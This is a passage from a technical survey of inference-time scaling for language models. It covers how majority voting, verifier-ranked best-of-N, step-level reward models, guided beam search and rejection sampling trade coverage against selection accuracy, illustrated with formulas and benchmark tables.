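They attribute this to the mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark, where a question is easy if the model's most common answer is correct and hard if it is not. On one hard AVERITEC claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so adding votes made the majority answer more likely to be wrong. Overall accuracy can rise and then fall if accuracy on the easy questions levels off while accuracy on the hard ones is still falling.

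The mathematics is simplest with two possible answers and an odd number of votes. Let q be the probability that a vote is correct, and add two votes to an existing 2n + 1. The winner changes only if it leads by one vote and both new votes go against it. There are C(2n + 1, n) ways to arrange the existing votes with the correct answer one behind, and the same number with it one ahead. Subtracting the chance of losing a correct result from the chance of gaining one gives:

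change in accuracy = C(2n + 1, n) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1)

The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below, so with two possible answers, accuracy on each question never reverses direction as samples increase. The middle factor shrinks more slowly for questions with q near one half, so most of the later change in accuracy comes from those questions.

Chen and colleagues simulated benchmarks of this kind, including some with q = 0.85 on the easy questions and 0.4 on the hard ones. If 40% of the questions are easy, the formula gives:

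| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 58.7% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 58.0% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 56.9% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 41% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 40% |

With seven votes, nearly all the easy questions are answered correctly, while accuracy on the hard ones can still fall by 29 points. The theorem in the paper has some of its conditions reversed and would predict a steady rise for these values. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives the correct condition for two groups of questions. If the chance of a correct sample is closer to 50% for the hard group than for the easy group, and overall accuracy rises at first, it must eventually fall.

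Liu also shows that the accuracy of a single vote predicts little about the rest of the curve. Five invented benchmarks all start at 75% accuracy. As votes are added, one stays flat, one falls quickly, one rises slowly, one rises and then falls, and one dips before rising above its starting point. With an unlimited variety of questions, a curve can change direction infinitely often.

Majority voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 64-sample vote was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions, although average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, voting lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions, while the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%.

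These results are compatible because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most its single-sample accuracy, p. Accuracy falls by at most 20 points if p is 0.2 and the most common answer is wrong, but it can rise by 55 points if p is 0.45 and the most common answer is correct.

It would help to know in advance which questions to vote on. Wang and colleagues found that agreement among the samples correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, but this did not hold in Bahuguna's experiment, where the vote on the questions with the highest agreement was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried accepting the leading answer if at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed on it, and voting over 64 samples otherwise. For Qwen, this used about 40 samples per question instead of 64, with almost the same accuracy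 (36.8% against 36.9%).

### When several answers are valid

Majority voting can fail even when most samples are correct if a question has more than one valid answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four valid answers each have a probability of 15% and one invalid answer has a probability of 40%. A single sample would be right 60% of the time, but a vote over many samples would almost always pick the invalid answer.

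One test of majority voting used questions about cause and effect. A typical question shows a diagram of which variables influence which and asks for any set of variables to control for in order to isolate a particular effect. Often several sets would work. Among 576 groups of eight samples that each contained at least one valid answer, an invalid answer had the most votes in 39%.

In a separate run with up to 32 samples per question, majority-vote accuracy reached 32.5% and did not improve between 16 and 32 samples. When a program checked each proposed set against the diagram, accuracy continued to rise, from 51.6% at 16 samples to 57.9% at 32. The program could accept a valid answer that appeared only once.

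GSM8K and MATH problems normally have one correct answer, but votes for it can still split if the program that counts them treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers. A grader that recognises the two as equal does not fix this if their votes have already been counted separately.

### Can more varied sampling raise the limit?

Drawing more samples cannot raise the accuracy at which majority voting levels off, because that limit depends only on which answer the generator is most likely to give. Changing how the generator samples might raise it. Bay and Yearick recommend making the answers more varied, for example with a higher temperature, different prompts or a mixture of models. They predict that accuracy will level off higher in settings with more varied answers, but they have not tested this. They propose drawing at least 256 solutions to each of at least 200 problems under several settings.

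The convergence proof does not imply that varying the prompt will improve the result of the vote. In the earlier example with concentrated errors, suppose a new prompt splits the 40% answer into two different errors with 20% each. The correct answer, still at 30%, would then win. But if the new prompt also lowered the correct answer to 15%, the vote would still fail. On a question with scattered errors, a similar drop could turn success into failure. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) argues more generally that variety improves the limit only where it moves the correct answer into first place, and that it can also move a correct answer out of first place.

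*Best-of-∞* (2025) estimates the accuracy that majority voting approaches as samples increase, both for single models and for weighted mixtures of models. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 questions, the estimated limit was 90.0% for the best single model and 93.3%, or one more question, for the best mixture, whose weights were chosen to be optimal.

Ma and Zhang tried several ways of replacing the result of a 16-sample vote. When they generated eight more responses from the same model and required at least seven to agree on a different answer, the result never changed. They then had the model write eight programs to solve each question, ran them, and accepted a new answer when at least six programs agreed on it. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Using a second model's responses helped some weaker models, but no combination of two models was clearly better than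 voting with the stronger one alone.

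## Choosing the answer a trained verifier scores highest

Best-of-N returns the solution with the highest score, however rare its answer is among the samples. It can therefore return a correct answer that appears less often than some wrong answer, which a majority vote cannot do. For the same reason, a single wrong solution makes the result wrong if it scores highest.

### The 2021 experiment on GSM8K

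Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers for GSM8K using GPT-3 models, mainly with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They followed three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training problems for two epochs. This is the generator.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution correct if its final answer matches the reference answer. With about 7,500 problems, this gives about 750,000 labelled solutions.
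3. Train a second model on these solutions for one epoch to predict the labels. This is the verifier.

For each test problem, the generator then wrote 100 new solutions, and the procedure returned the one the verifier scored highest. Labeling required no human judgment beyond the reference answers, but the labels did not account for faulty reasoning.

The verifier was a language model that started as a copy of the generator. It was trained to predict both the labels and the text of solutions, which worked better than predicting the labels alone. By default, it output a probability of correctness after every token. A version that gave one score at the end of the solution improved faster at first, but it soon began to overfit and the token-by-token version overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring every token makes the verifier rely more on the reasoning and less on memorized final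 answers.

With the full training set, the 6B generator and 6B verifier slightly outperformed a single guess from the fine-tuned 175B model. The paper equates this gain with making the model about 30 times larger (175 divided by 6 is 29). This compares model size but not compute, because the small models write and score 100 solutions per problem while the large one writes one. With small training sets, the verifiers gave no benefit, probably because they memorized correct answers before learning more general signs of good reasoning.

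Best-of-100 returned the correct answer to the kennel problem, 147, at both model sizes, while single guesses from the fine-tuned models gave 49 and 56. It failed at both sizes on a problem about the total weight of the books Cindy carries. She has a maths book and a science book weighing 2 pounds each, a 4-pound French book, a 3-pound English book and a history book twice as heavy as the English one, which total 17 pounds. The 6B verifier gave its highest score to a solution that left out the maths and science books and answered 13, and the 175B verifier chose one that answered 15.

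Cobbe and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, probably in part because the large generator had higher coverage. But the small verifier was still very useful, which led them to suggest that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

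### The peak at 400 samples

Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6B verifier on 100 solutions per problem, then used it to rank larger numbers of solutions at test time. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Their explanation is that a larger search is more likely to find "adversarial" solutions, which are wrong but still score highly. Past 400, this risk outweighed the benefit of having more correct solutions to choose from.

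Suppose the generator writes a particular wrong solution once in every 1,000 samples on average. That solution has a 10% chance of appearing among 100 samples, a 33% chance among 400 and a 96% chance among 3,200. Most rare wrong solutions get low scores and do no harm, but best-of-N returns one if it scores higher than every other sample. The verifier may also have had little training on such solutions, since its training data included only 100 samples per problem.

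Cobbe and colleagues ranked 100 solutions instead of 400 in most of their experiments, because 100 gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

They improved accuracy further by letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. The invented scores for the kennel problem show how this can help. The top score, 0.95, went to a solution that answered 56, and the next two, 0.90 and 0.80, went to solutions with the correct answer, 147. Best-of-N returns 56, but 147 wins a vote among the top three by two to one. If all ten solutions vote, the result is the plain majority answer, 49. So the vote must include enough solutions to outvote a single bad one, without including so many that low-scoring solutions decide the result.

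On GSM8K, the best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200 samples. As a share of the samples, that is a drop from 3–5% to about 1%.

### Reward models on 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues tested selection on a much larger scale, using the 10,000 solutions per problem they had drawn to measure coverage. They scored the solutions with an existing reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, which ranked highly on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. They compared best-of-N with plain majority voting and with a score-weighted vote.

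In a score-weighted vote, each solution adds its score to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. For the ten kennel solutions, the totals are:

| Final answer | Number of samples | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 147 (correct) | 2 | 1.70 |
| 56 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 49 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.05 |

Here the weighted vote returns the correct answer, although both best-of-N and the plain vote return wrong ones.

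On GSM8K and MATH, all three methods improved with the first samples and then levelled off. The plateau begins at around 100 samples according to the paper's main text, before 100 according to a figure caption, and at "several hundred" according to the abstract. These differences are small in an experiment that runs to 10,000 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, no method gained as much as one percentage point beyond 100 samples, while coverage gained about 16. Even for the method that gained most, the selection gap widened from 42 points to 57.

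That extra coverage comes mostly from problems with p below 1%, so best-of-N can benefit from it only if the verifier scores a correct solution above thousands of wrong ones. Brown and colleagues singled out the reward model for its poor performance. A better verifier should have valid reasoning to detect, at least on GSM8K, where they found it in most of the rare correct solutions they read.

### Scoring each step

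The verifiers so far learned from labels on whole solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) calls these outcome reward models and contrasts them with process reward models, which score individual steps. For a question q and a solution with steps x₁, x₂ and so on, the two kinds output:

- outcome reward model: the probability that the final answer is correct, given q and the whole solution
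- process reward model: the probability that step xₜ is correct, given q and the steps before it

Step labels are harder to get than labels on whole solutions, because the reference answer does not show where a solution went wrong.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of solutions to MATH problems. They released 800,000 of the labels, covering about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and stopped at the first incorrect one. The researchers deliberately showed them "convincing" failures, solutions with a wrong final answer that their best step-level verifier at the time scored highly. Such solutions are the most likely to make best-of-N select a wrong answer.

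Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step probabilities, which is the probability that every step is correct if the verifier's estimates are right. The product tends to penalize long solutions. Four steps with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.81, while ten steps with 0.97 each give 0.74, even though each step of the longer solution has a higher probability.

They ranked up to 1,860 solutions per problem on 500 MATH test problems. At that number, accuracy was:

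| Method | Accuracy with 1,860 samples |
|---|---|
| Highest score from the step-level verifier | 78.2% |
| Highest score from the outcome verifier | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The step-level verifier's lead grew with the number of candidates. Some of its advantage may come from the choice of training solutions rather than the step labels, since Lightman and colleagues found that selecting informative solutions for labelling made process supervision significantly more effective. Later papers sometimes omit the sample count. For example, *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives 78.2% as the accuracy of process reward models on MATH without mentioning that this required 1,860 solutions per problem.

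### Discarding partial solutions

A verifier that can score unfinished solutions can also guide the generator while it writes. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a common version, step-level beam search. If the search keeps eight partial solutions at a time, each round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes eight possible next steps for each of the eight partial solutions, making 64 candidates.
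2. The verifier scores all 64.
3. The search keeps the eight with the highest scores and discards the other 56.

The rounds continue until the search has eight complete solutions.

Yu and colleagues ran such searches on GSM8K and MATH with two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. One kind of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the correct answer, and the other judged whether the steps were correct. They compared the coverage of the search with that of plain sampling at the same number of complete solutions, and left open how to choose a final answer.

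With one complete solution, the search was far ahead of plain sampling, leading by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K when guided by the step-level verifier. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, plain sampling overtook the search guided by the outcome-trained verifier at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The comparison favors the search, which writes eight candidate steps for every one it keeps.

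The table shows how many points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to plain sampling with DeepSeekMath 7B.

| MATH difficulty level | Outcome-trained verifier, 1 solution | Outcome-trained verifier, 32 solutions | Step-level verifier, 1 solution | Step-level verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
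| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The losses are generally larger on harder problems, where search should help most. They also grew when the training data left out the level being tested. For the outcome-trained verifier, the loss at level 5 went from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

A poor verifier cannot reduce coverage in best-of-N, because it scores the samples after they have all been generated. In a guided search, however, the verifier helps determine which solutions the generator finishes. If the search discards every promising partial solution at some step, the correct answer may never appear. A search with a 95% chance of keeping at least one promising partial solution at each of five steps has a 0.95^5, or 77%, chance of still having one at the end.

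Yu and colleagues checked whether this was the cause by finishing each partial solution several times (4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH) and counting it as valid if any attempt reached the correct answer. They attributed between 77% and 89% of the failed searches to the outcome-trained verifier discarding all the valid partial solutions, and the rest to the generator not writing any. This may overstate how many failures the verifier caused, because a partial solution on MATH counts as valid even if only one of its 16 attempts succeeds.

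A second test gives stronger evidence against the ranking. The researchers drew partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. This kept a valid one more often on both benchmarks. On MATH, the largest improvement, 6.1 points, came from the setting closest to equal odds for every partial solution. Random drawing may help because the highest-ranked partial solutions resemble each other, so when one is wrong, the others often are too. Finishing each partial solution once and scoring the complete version also helped on MATH, but by only 1.7 points.

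### When the correct answer is in the minority

Later research looked more closely at which questions a verifier helps with. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman built a verifier by reversing the usual order of reasoning. The generator, a version of Qwen3-0.6B, reads a question, writes its reasoning, then gives an answer. A second model learns to write the reasoning from the question and the answer. It scores a sample by calculating the probability of the sample's reasoning given its answer, averaged over the tokens. Part of its training pushes this score higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

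The test used 32 samples per question on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game where the goal is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 41 as 5 × 7 + 2 × 3. The table includes only questions with both correct and wrong samples, and splits them by whether the correct samples were a minority.

| Questions | Number of questions | Highest verifier score | Majority vote | Random sample |
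|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the verifier was twice as accurate as the vote on questions where most samples were wrong, gaining about 27 questions. It lost about 23 questions where most samples were correct, because the vote was almost always right on those. Overall, the two methods were nearly tied, at 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for the vote, and Korman treats the difference as noise. A verifier can therefore fix many of the vote's failures and still barely raise overall accuracy, unless there is some way to tell which questions need it.

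The Countdown results are much better but less informative about word problems. A Countdown answer is a whole expression that shows most of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. A short program could also check the expression perfectly. Even simply returning the sample with the shortest reasoning scored 86.9% on the mixed Countdown questions, compared with 75.3% for majority vote.

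Korman also tried stopping as soon as one sample's score passed a threshold. The first column below gives the approximate average number of samples drawn.

| Samples drawn | Countdown, verifier | Countdown, vote | GSM8K, verifier | GSM8K, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 74.6% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

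The verifier's accuracy hardly changes after four samples on Countdown, and on GSM8K it rises by less than two points between two samples and 32. Accuracy doesn't fall on either task, but 32 samples is far fewer than the 400 at which the 2021 verifier's accuracy peaked.

### Reading all the candidates together

All the verifiers above score each candidate solution without seeing the others, so they ignore whether the candidates agree. Kim, Jang and colleagues, in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that takes in all the candidates at once. It receives the generator's internal representation of each final answer and the share of candidates that agree with that answer, and it averages its raw scores across candidates with the same answer. It therefore combines a vote with a judgment of the solutions, and it learns from labelled examples how much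 weight to give each.

The generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of verifier on one candidate at a time to isolate the benefit of reading the candidates together. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter step-level verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers on 448 olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench.

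| Selection method | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 41.1% | 44.8% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Small verifier, one candidate at a time: highest score | 41.1% | 46.8% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| The same scores in a weighted vote | 41.1% | 47.6% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 7B step-level verifier: highest score | 41.1% | 47.4% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| The same scores in a weighted vote | 41.1% | 46.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
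| Small verifier, all candidates together: highest score | 41.1% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 53.7% |

With 64 samples, the joint verifier was the most accurate method on all five benchmarks in the study, by 1.1 to 3.4 points. It had no consistent advantage with four samples, probably because four candidates give little information about how the generator's answers are distributed.

Another way to compare candidates is to put them all in a language model's prompt. In an appendix to *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025) report giving Gemini 2.5 Pro one correct solution and between 0 and 12 wrong ones, in random order, and asking it to solve the problem. They used two AIME 2025 questions that the model usually got wrong without help, with 30 calls for each number of wrong solutions. Accuracy declined as the number of wrong solutions grew.

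Two questions are very little evidence, and with 30 calls per measurement, the standard error is as high as 9 points. The model also wrote a new answer each time, so it could have solved the problem itself instead of identifying the correct candidate. Lengthening the list from one solution to 13 also lowered the proportion of correct solutions, because each list contained only one. In repeated sampling, that proportion stays about the same as N grows, so a longer list would usually contain more correct solutions as well as more wrong ones.

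Bateni and colleagues use the result to motivate a simple model of a trade-off. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability x, and the chance that the language model makes use of a correct one shrinks by a factor r with every extra candidate. If it always fails when none is correct, then with k candidates:

chance of success = r^(k−1) × [1 − (1 − x)^k]

As k increases, the first factor, the chance of choosing a correct candidate when there is one, falls, while the second, coverage, rises. With x = 0.2 and r = 0.95, the success rate rises from 20% with one candidate to a peak of 58% with eight, then drops to 37% with 20. The formula doesn't account for the benefit of having several correct candidates, so it probably exaggerates the decline for ordinary samples.

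### Why some curves fall and others flatten

The OlympiadBench results separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the rule that uses them. With the small verifier that reads one candidate at a time, best-of-N accuracy falls from 49.0% at 16 samples to 46.3% at 64. When the same scores weight a vote, accuracy rises from 51.0% to 52.1%. The scores have not changed, so the decline must come from choosing the single highest one. (This was the only clear fall among the five benchmarks. On the others, the same verifier's accuracy rose or stayed within a point.)

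In best-of-N, an extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current highest score. The change in accuracy therefore depends on how often solutions with extremely high scores are correct. Accuracy rises if higher scores in this range are more likely to belong to correct solutions, levels off if they are all about equally reliable, and falls if the very highest scores go mostly to unusual mistakes. A verifier can have this last problem even if it is good at separating typical correct solutions from typical wrong ones, because errors on solutions with extremely high scores have little effect on its average performance.

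A weighted vote is less sensitive to a single bad score. As N grows, each answer's total approaches its frequency multiplied by its average score, so one extreme score matters less. The winning answer to each question eventually stops changing, and the benchmark curve flattens. As with a plain vote, the winner can still be wrong if a wrong answer is common enough or, in the weighted case, if its average score is high enough.

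However, weighting the votes does not always improve accuracy. With the 7B step-level verifier, it lowered accuracy at 64 samples from 52.2% to 49.3%, close to the plain vote's 48.4%. The scores may have been too similar to have much influence. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but a weighted vote also depends on their relative sizes. If we add 10 to every score in the kennel example, best-of-N still returns 56, but the weighted vote switches from 147 to 49. Each solution now has a weight between 10 and 11, so the most common answer wins.

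The joint verifier averages the scores of candidates with the same answer before picking the highest, which gives it some of the protection of a vote. A strange solution can no longer win on its own score if others with the same answer score poorly, but it still can if no other sample shares its answer.

It is hard to say why the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier fell after 400 samples while the step-level verifier kept extending its lead up to 1,860. The step-level verifier's human labels targeted convincing mistakes that a verifier might score highly, which may well have helped, but the two experiments also used different models and benchmarks. Many of the newer experiments stop at 32 or 64 samples, where the 2021 verifier's accuracy was still rising, so they can't rule out a later decline.

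## How false positives cap accuracy

Some verifiers only accept or reject a solution. A test suite passes or fails a program, and a prompted language model often ends its check with "correct" or "incorrect". Rejection sampling suits these verifiers because it returns the first solution they accept. But if the verifier accepts even a few wrong solutions, accuracy on a question has a limit that more samples cannot raise.

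### The formula and its ceiling

Suppose a question has single-sample accuracy p, and on that question the verifier has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. Both rates stay fixed here, although moving the acceptance threshold of a scored verifier would change them together, along its ROC curve. Iyengar works with two probabilities:

- a = tp, the chance that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it
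- s = a + f(1 − p), the chance that the verifier accepts a sample, correct or not

The accuracy of rejection sampling with at most N samples follows in three steps:

1. The procedure returns the kth sample if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 and accepts the kth. The chance that this happens and the kth sample is correct is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a.
2. Adding these chances for k = 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is:

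   selected-answer accuracy = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

3. As N grows, (1 − s)^N shrinks to zero and accuracy approaches a/s.

The factor in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N samples. The other factor, a/s, is precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. More samples raise only the chance of an acceptance, so accuracy cannot exceed precision. The formula also holds if the generator writes all N solutions and one accepted solution is picked at random. It counts a question as failed if the verifier rejects every solution.

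If p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.09 and s = 0.18. Accuracy is 9% with one sample and 43% with ten, but it can't exceed 50% because half of the solutions the verifier accepts are wrong. Coverage is 65% with ten samples and approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

The 9% is lower than the 10% the generator would get without a verifier. With one sample, the verifier can only lower accuracy, by rejecting a correct solution, because there is no other solution to choose. Iyengar found a similar loss on a software-repair benchmark, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

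The ceiling is easier to understand as odds, meaning the ratio of correct to wrong:

odds that an accepted solution is correct = [p/(1 − p)] × (t/f)

In the example, the generator's odds of a correct solution are 1 to 9, and the verifier multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds. Halving f to 0.05 doubles the odds and raises the accuracy ceiling to 67%, while raising t from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 53%. Rejecting a tenth of the correct solutions mostly just requires more samples, since another correct one will turn up later. But the procedure stops once it accepts a wrong solution, so later samples can't correct the error.

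### Why hard questions suffer most

The next table gives the ceiling for several levels of difficulty, with t = 0.9 throughout.

| Single-sample accuracy | Ceiling with f = 10% | Ceiling with f = 5% | Ceiling with f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 8% |

A false positive rate that barely lowers the accuracy ceiling on an easy question makes the verifier nearly useless on a hard one. When p is 1%, there are 99 wrong solutions for every correct one, so a ceiling of 50% requires f below 1%.

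Real verifiers probably do worse on hard questions than the table suggests, because t also falls as questions get harder. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognised correct solutions less often on harder problems, while their rate of rejecting wrong solutions showed no clear trend. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, they had made a mistake in their own working for 39.1% of the correct solutions they rejected. Since the ceiling depends on t/f, halving t lowers it as much as doubling f.

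This explains much of the selection gap at large N, because the late gains in coverage come from questions with very small p, which have the lowest ceilings. The table below uses the three questions from the earlier coverage example, with p = 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001, and a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Samples per question | Coverage | Selected-answer accuracy | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
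| 1 | 33% | 30% | 3 |
| 10 | 55% | 48% | 8 |
| 100 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 50% | 38 |

Coverage rises by 18 points between 100 and 1,000 samples, but selected-answer accuracy rises by less than 0.1 points. All the new coverage comes from the hardest question, where fewer than 1% of accepted solutions are correct.

The curve also flattens much sooner than coverage does. If t and f are both at least 10% on every question, each sample has at least a 10% chance of acceptance, so after 44 samples the verifier has accepted something at least 99% of the time. By contrast, a verifier with f = 0.01% has at most a 1% chance of accepting any wrong solution among 100 samples, since the chance for N samples is at most N × f. In an experiment of that size, the verifier would look perfect, and the ceiling would matter only with thousands of samples.

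Iyengar uses the formula to plan budgets from a small labelled pilot, and also tested how well it forecasts accuracy. With 32 samples per question and a simulated verifier, the formula predicted accuracy at up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same data. This was an easy test because the simulation met the formula's assumptions. On programming problems with real test suites, the formula's advantage over the power law shrank to about 0.6 points.

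Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the ceiling to measure how much a verifier helps. They define "verifier gain" as precision minus the generator's own accuracy. They compared it with the results of rejection sampling for 144 generator-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per question. The correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect, because verifier gain describes the limit as the number of attempts grows.

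Precision pooled over a whole benchmark, however, may greatly overstate the accuracy a verifier can reach. In the three-question example, 82% of all accepted solutions are correct, because most of them come from the easy question. Rejection sampling returns only one answer per question, so its accuracy limit is the average of the three ceilings, 50%. Pooled precision may still rank verifiers well, which is what a correlation tests.

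### When a wrong answer has a cost

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had earlier argued for such a ceiling using programming tasks. Their verifier was the small test suite that came with each task, and a much larger suite determined whether a program was correct. With unlimited attempts, a generator's accuracy would equal the share of its passing programs that were correct. For the weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match it however many programs they wrote.

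The same researchers asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong answer does damage. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests, and nothing if no program passed. They treated computation as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, and with a high enough penalty it was best to make no attempts.

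On a single question, the formula gives no reason to stop after a few attempts. Every accepted solution has the same chance of being correct, so if one attempt is worth making, so is the next. The reason to stop comes from mixing easy and hard questions. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B with a model in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Putting those values into the formula, with a cost of 1 for a wrong answer, gives:

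| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.43 |

By the third attempt, almost all the remaining tasks are hard. That attempt adds 2.8 points of correct answers and 3.9 points of wrong ones, so the reward falls. Accuracy never falls in this model, so if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, false positives limit the benefit of sampling but never reverse it.

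### Two quantities called the false positive rate

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more false positives. Iyengar, who analysed the samples they released, found that stronger models do. Both findings can be true because they concern different shares:

- Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision.
- Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, which is f.

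Across 17 models on one set of programming tasks, Iyengar's f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but f is a different quantity and moves in the opposite direction. The table applies these two values of f to 1,000 solutions from each of two generators. In this example, the single-sample accuracies are invented and the tests accept every correct solution.

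| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 5% | 90% |
| Correct solutions, all accepted | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong solutions | 950 | 100 |
| Share of wrong solutions accepted (f) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 14 | 31 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 22% | 3% |

The strong generator's mistakes are about 20 times as likely to pass, but it makes so few of them that its accepted solutions are far more reliable. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that when f is constant, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong always falls as p rises. If f also rises, the share still falls as long as f grows by a smaller factor than the generator's odds of being correct. In the table, f grows 21-fold and the odds grow 171-fold.

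The balance can be much worse on questions that the stronger generator still rarely solves. Zhou and colleagues measured f on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. It accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. If each generator has p = 0.1 on some question and the verifier accepts every correct solution, the ceiling is 26% for the weaker generator and 12% for the stronger one, barely above the 10% that either would score without a verifier.

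Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong ones may miss a case early and then reason consistently, which leaves a verifier few signs of the error. A separate language model found fewer surface errors in the stronger generators' solutions. As a result, verification helped weak and medium generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a verifier and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

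When the verifier gives scores, some of this effect may be due to calibration. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those of an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of 19 reward models. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores overall, for both correct and wrong answers. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite, because it has no threshold.

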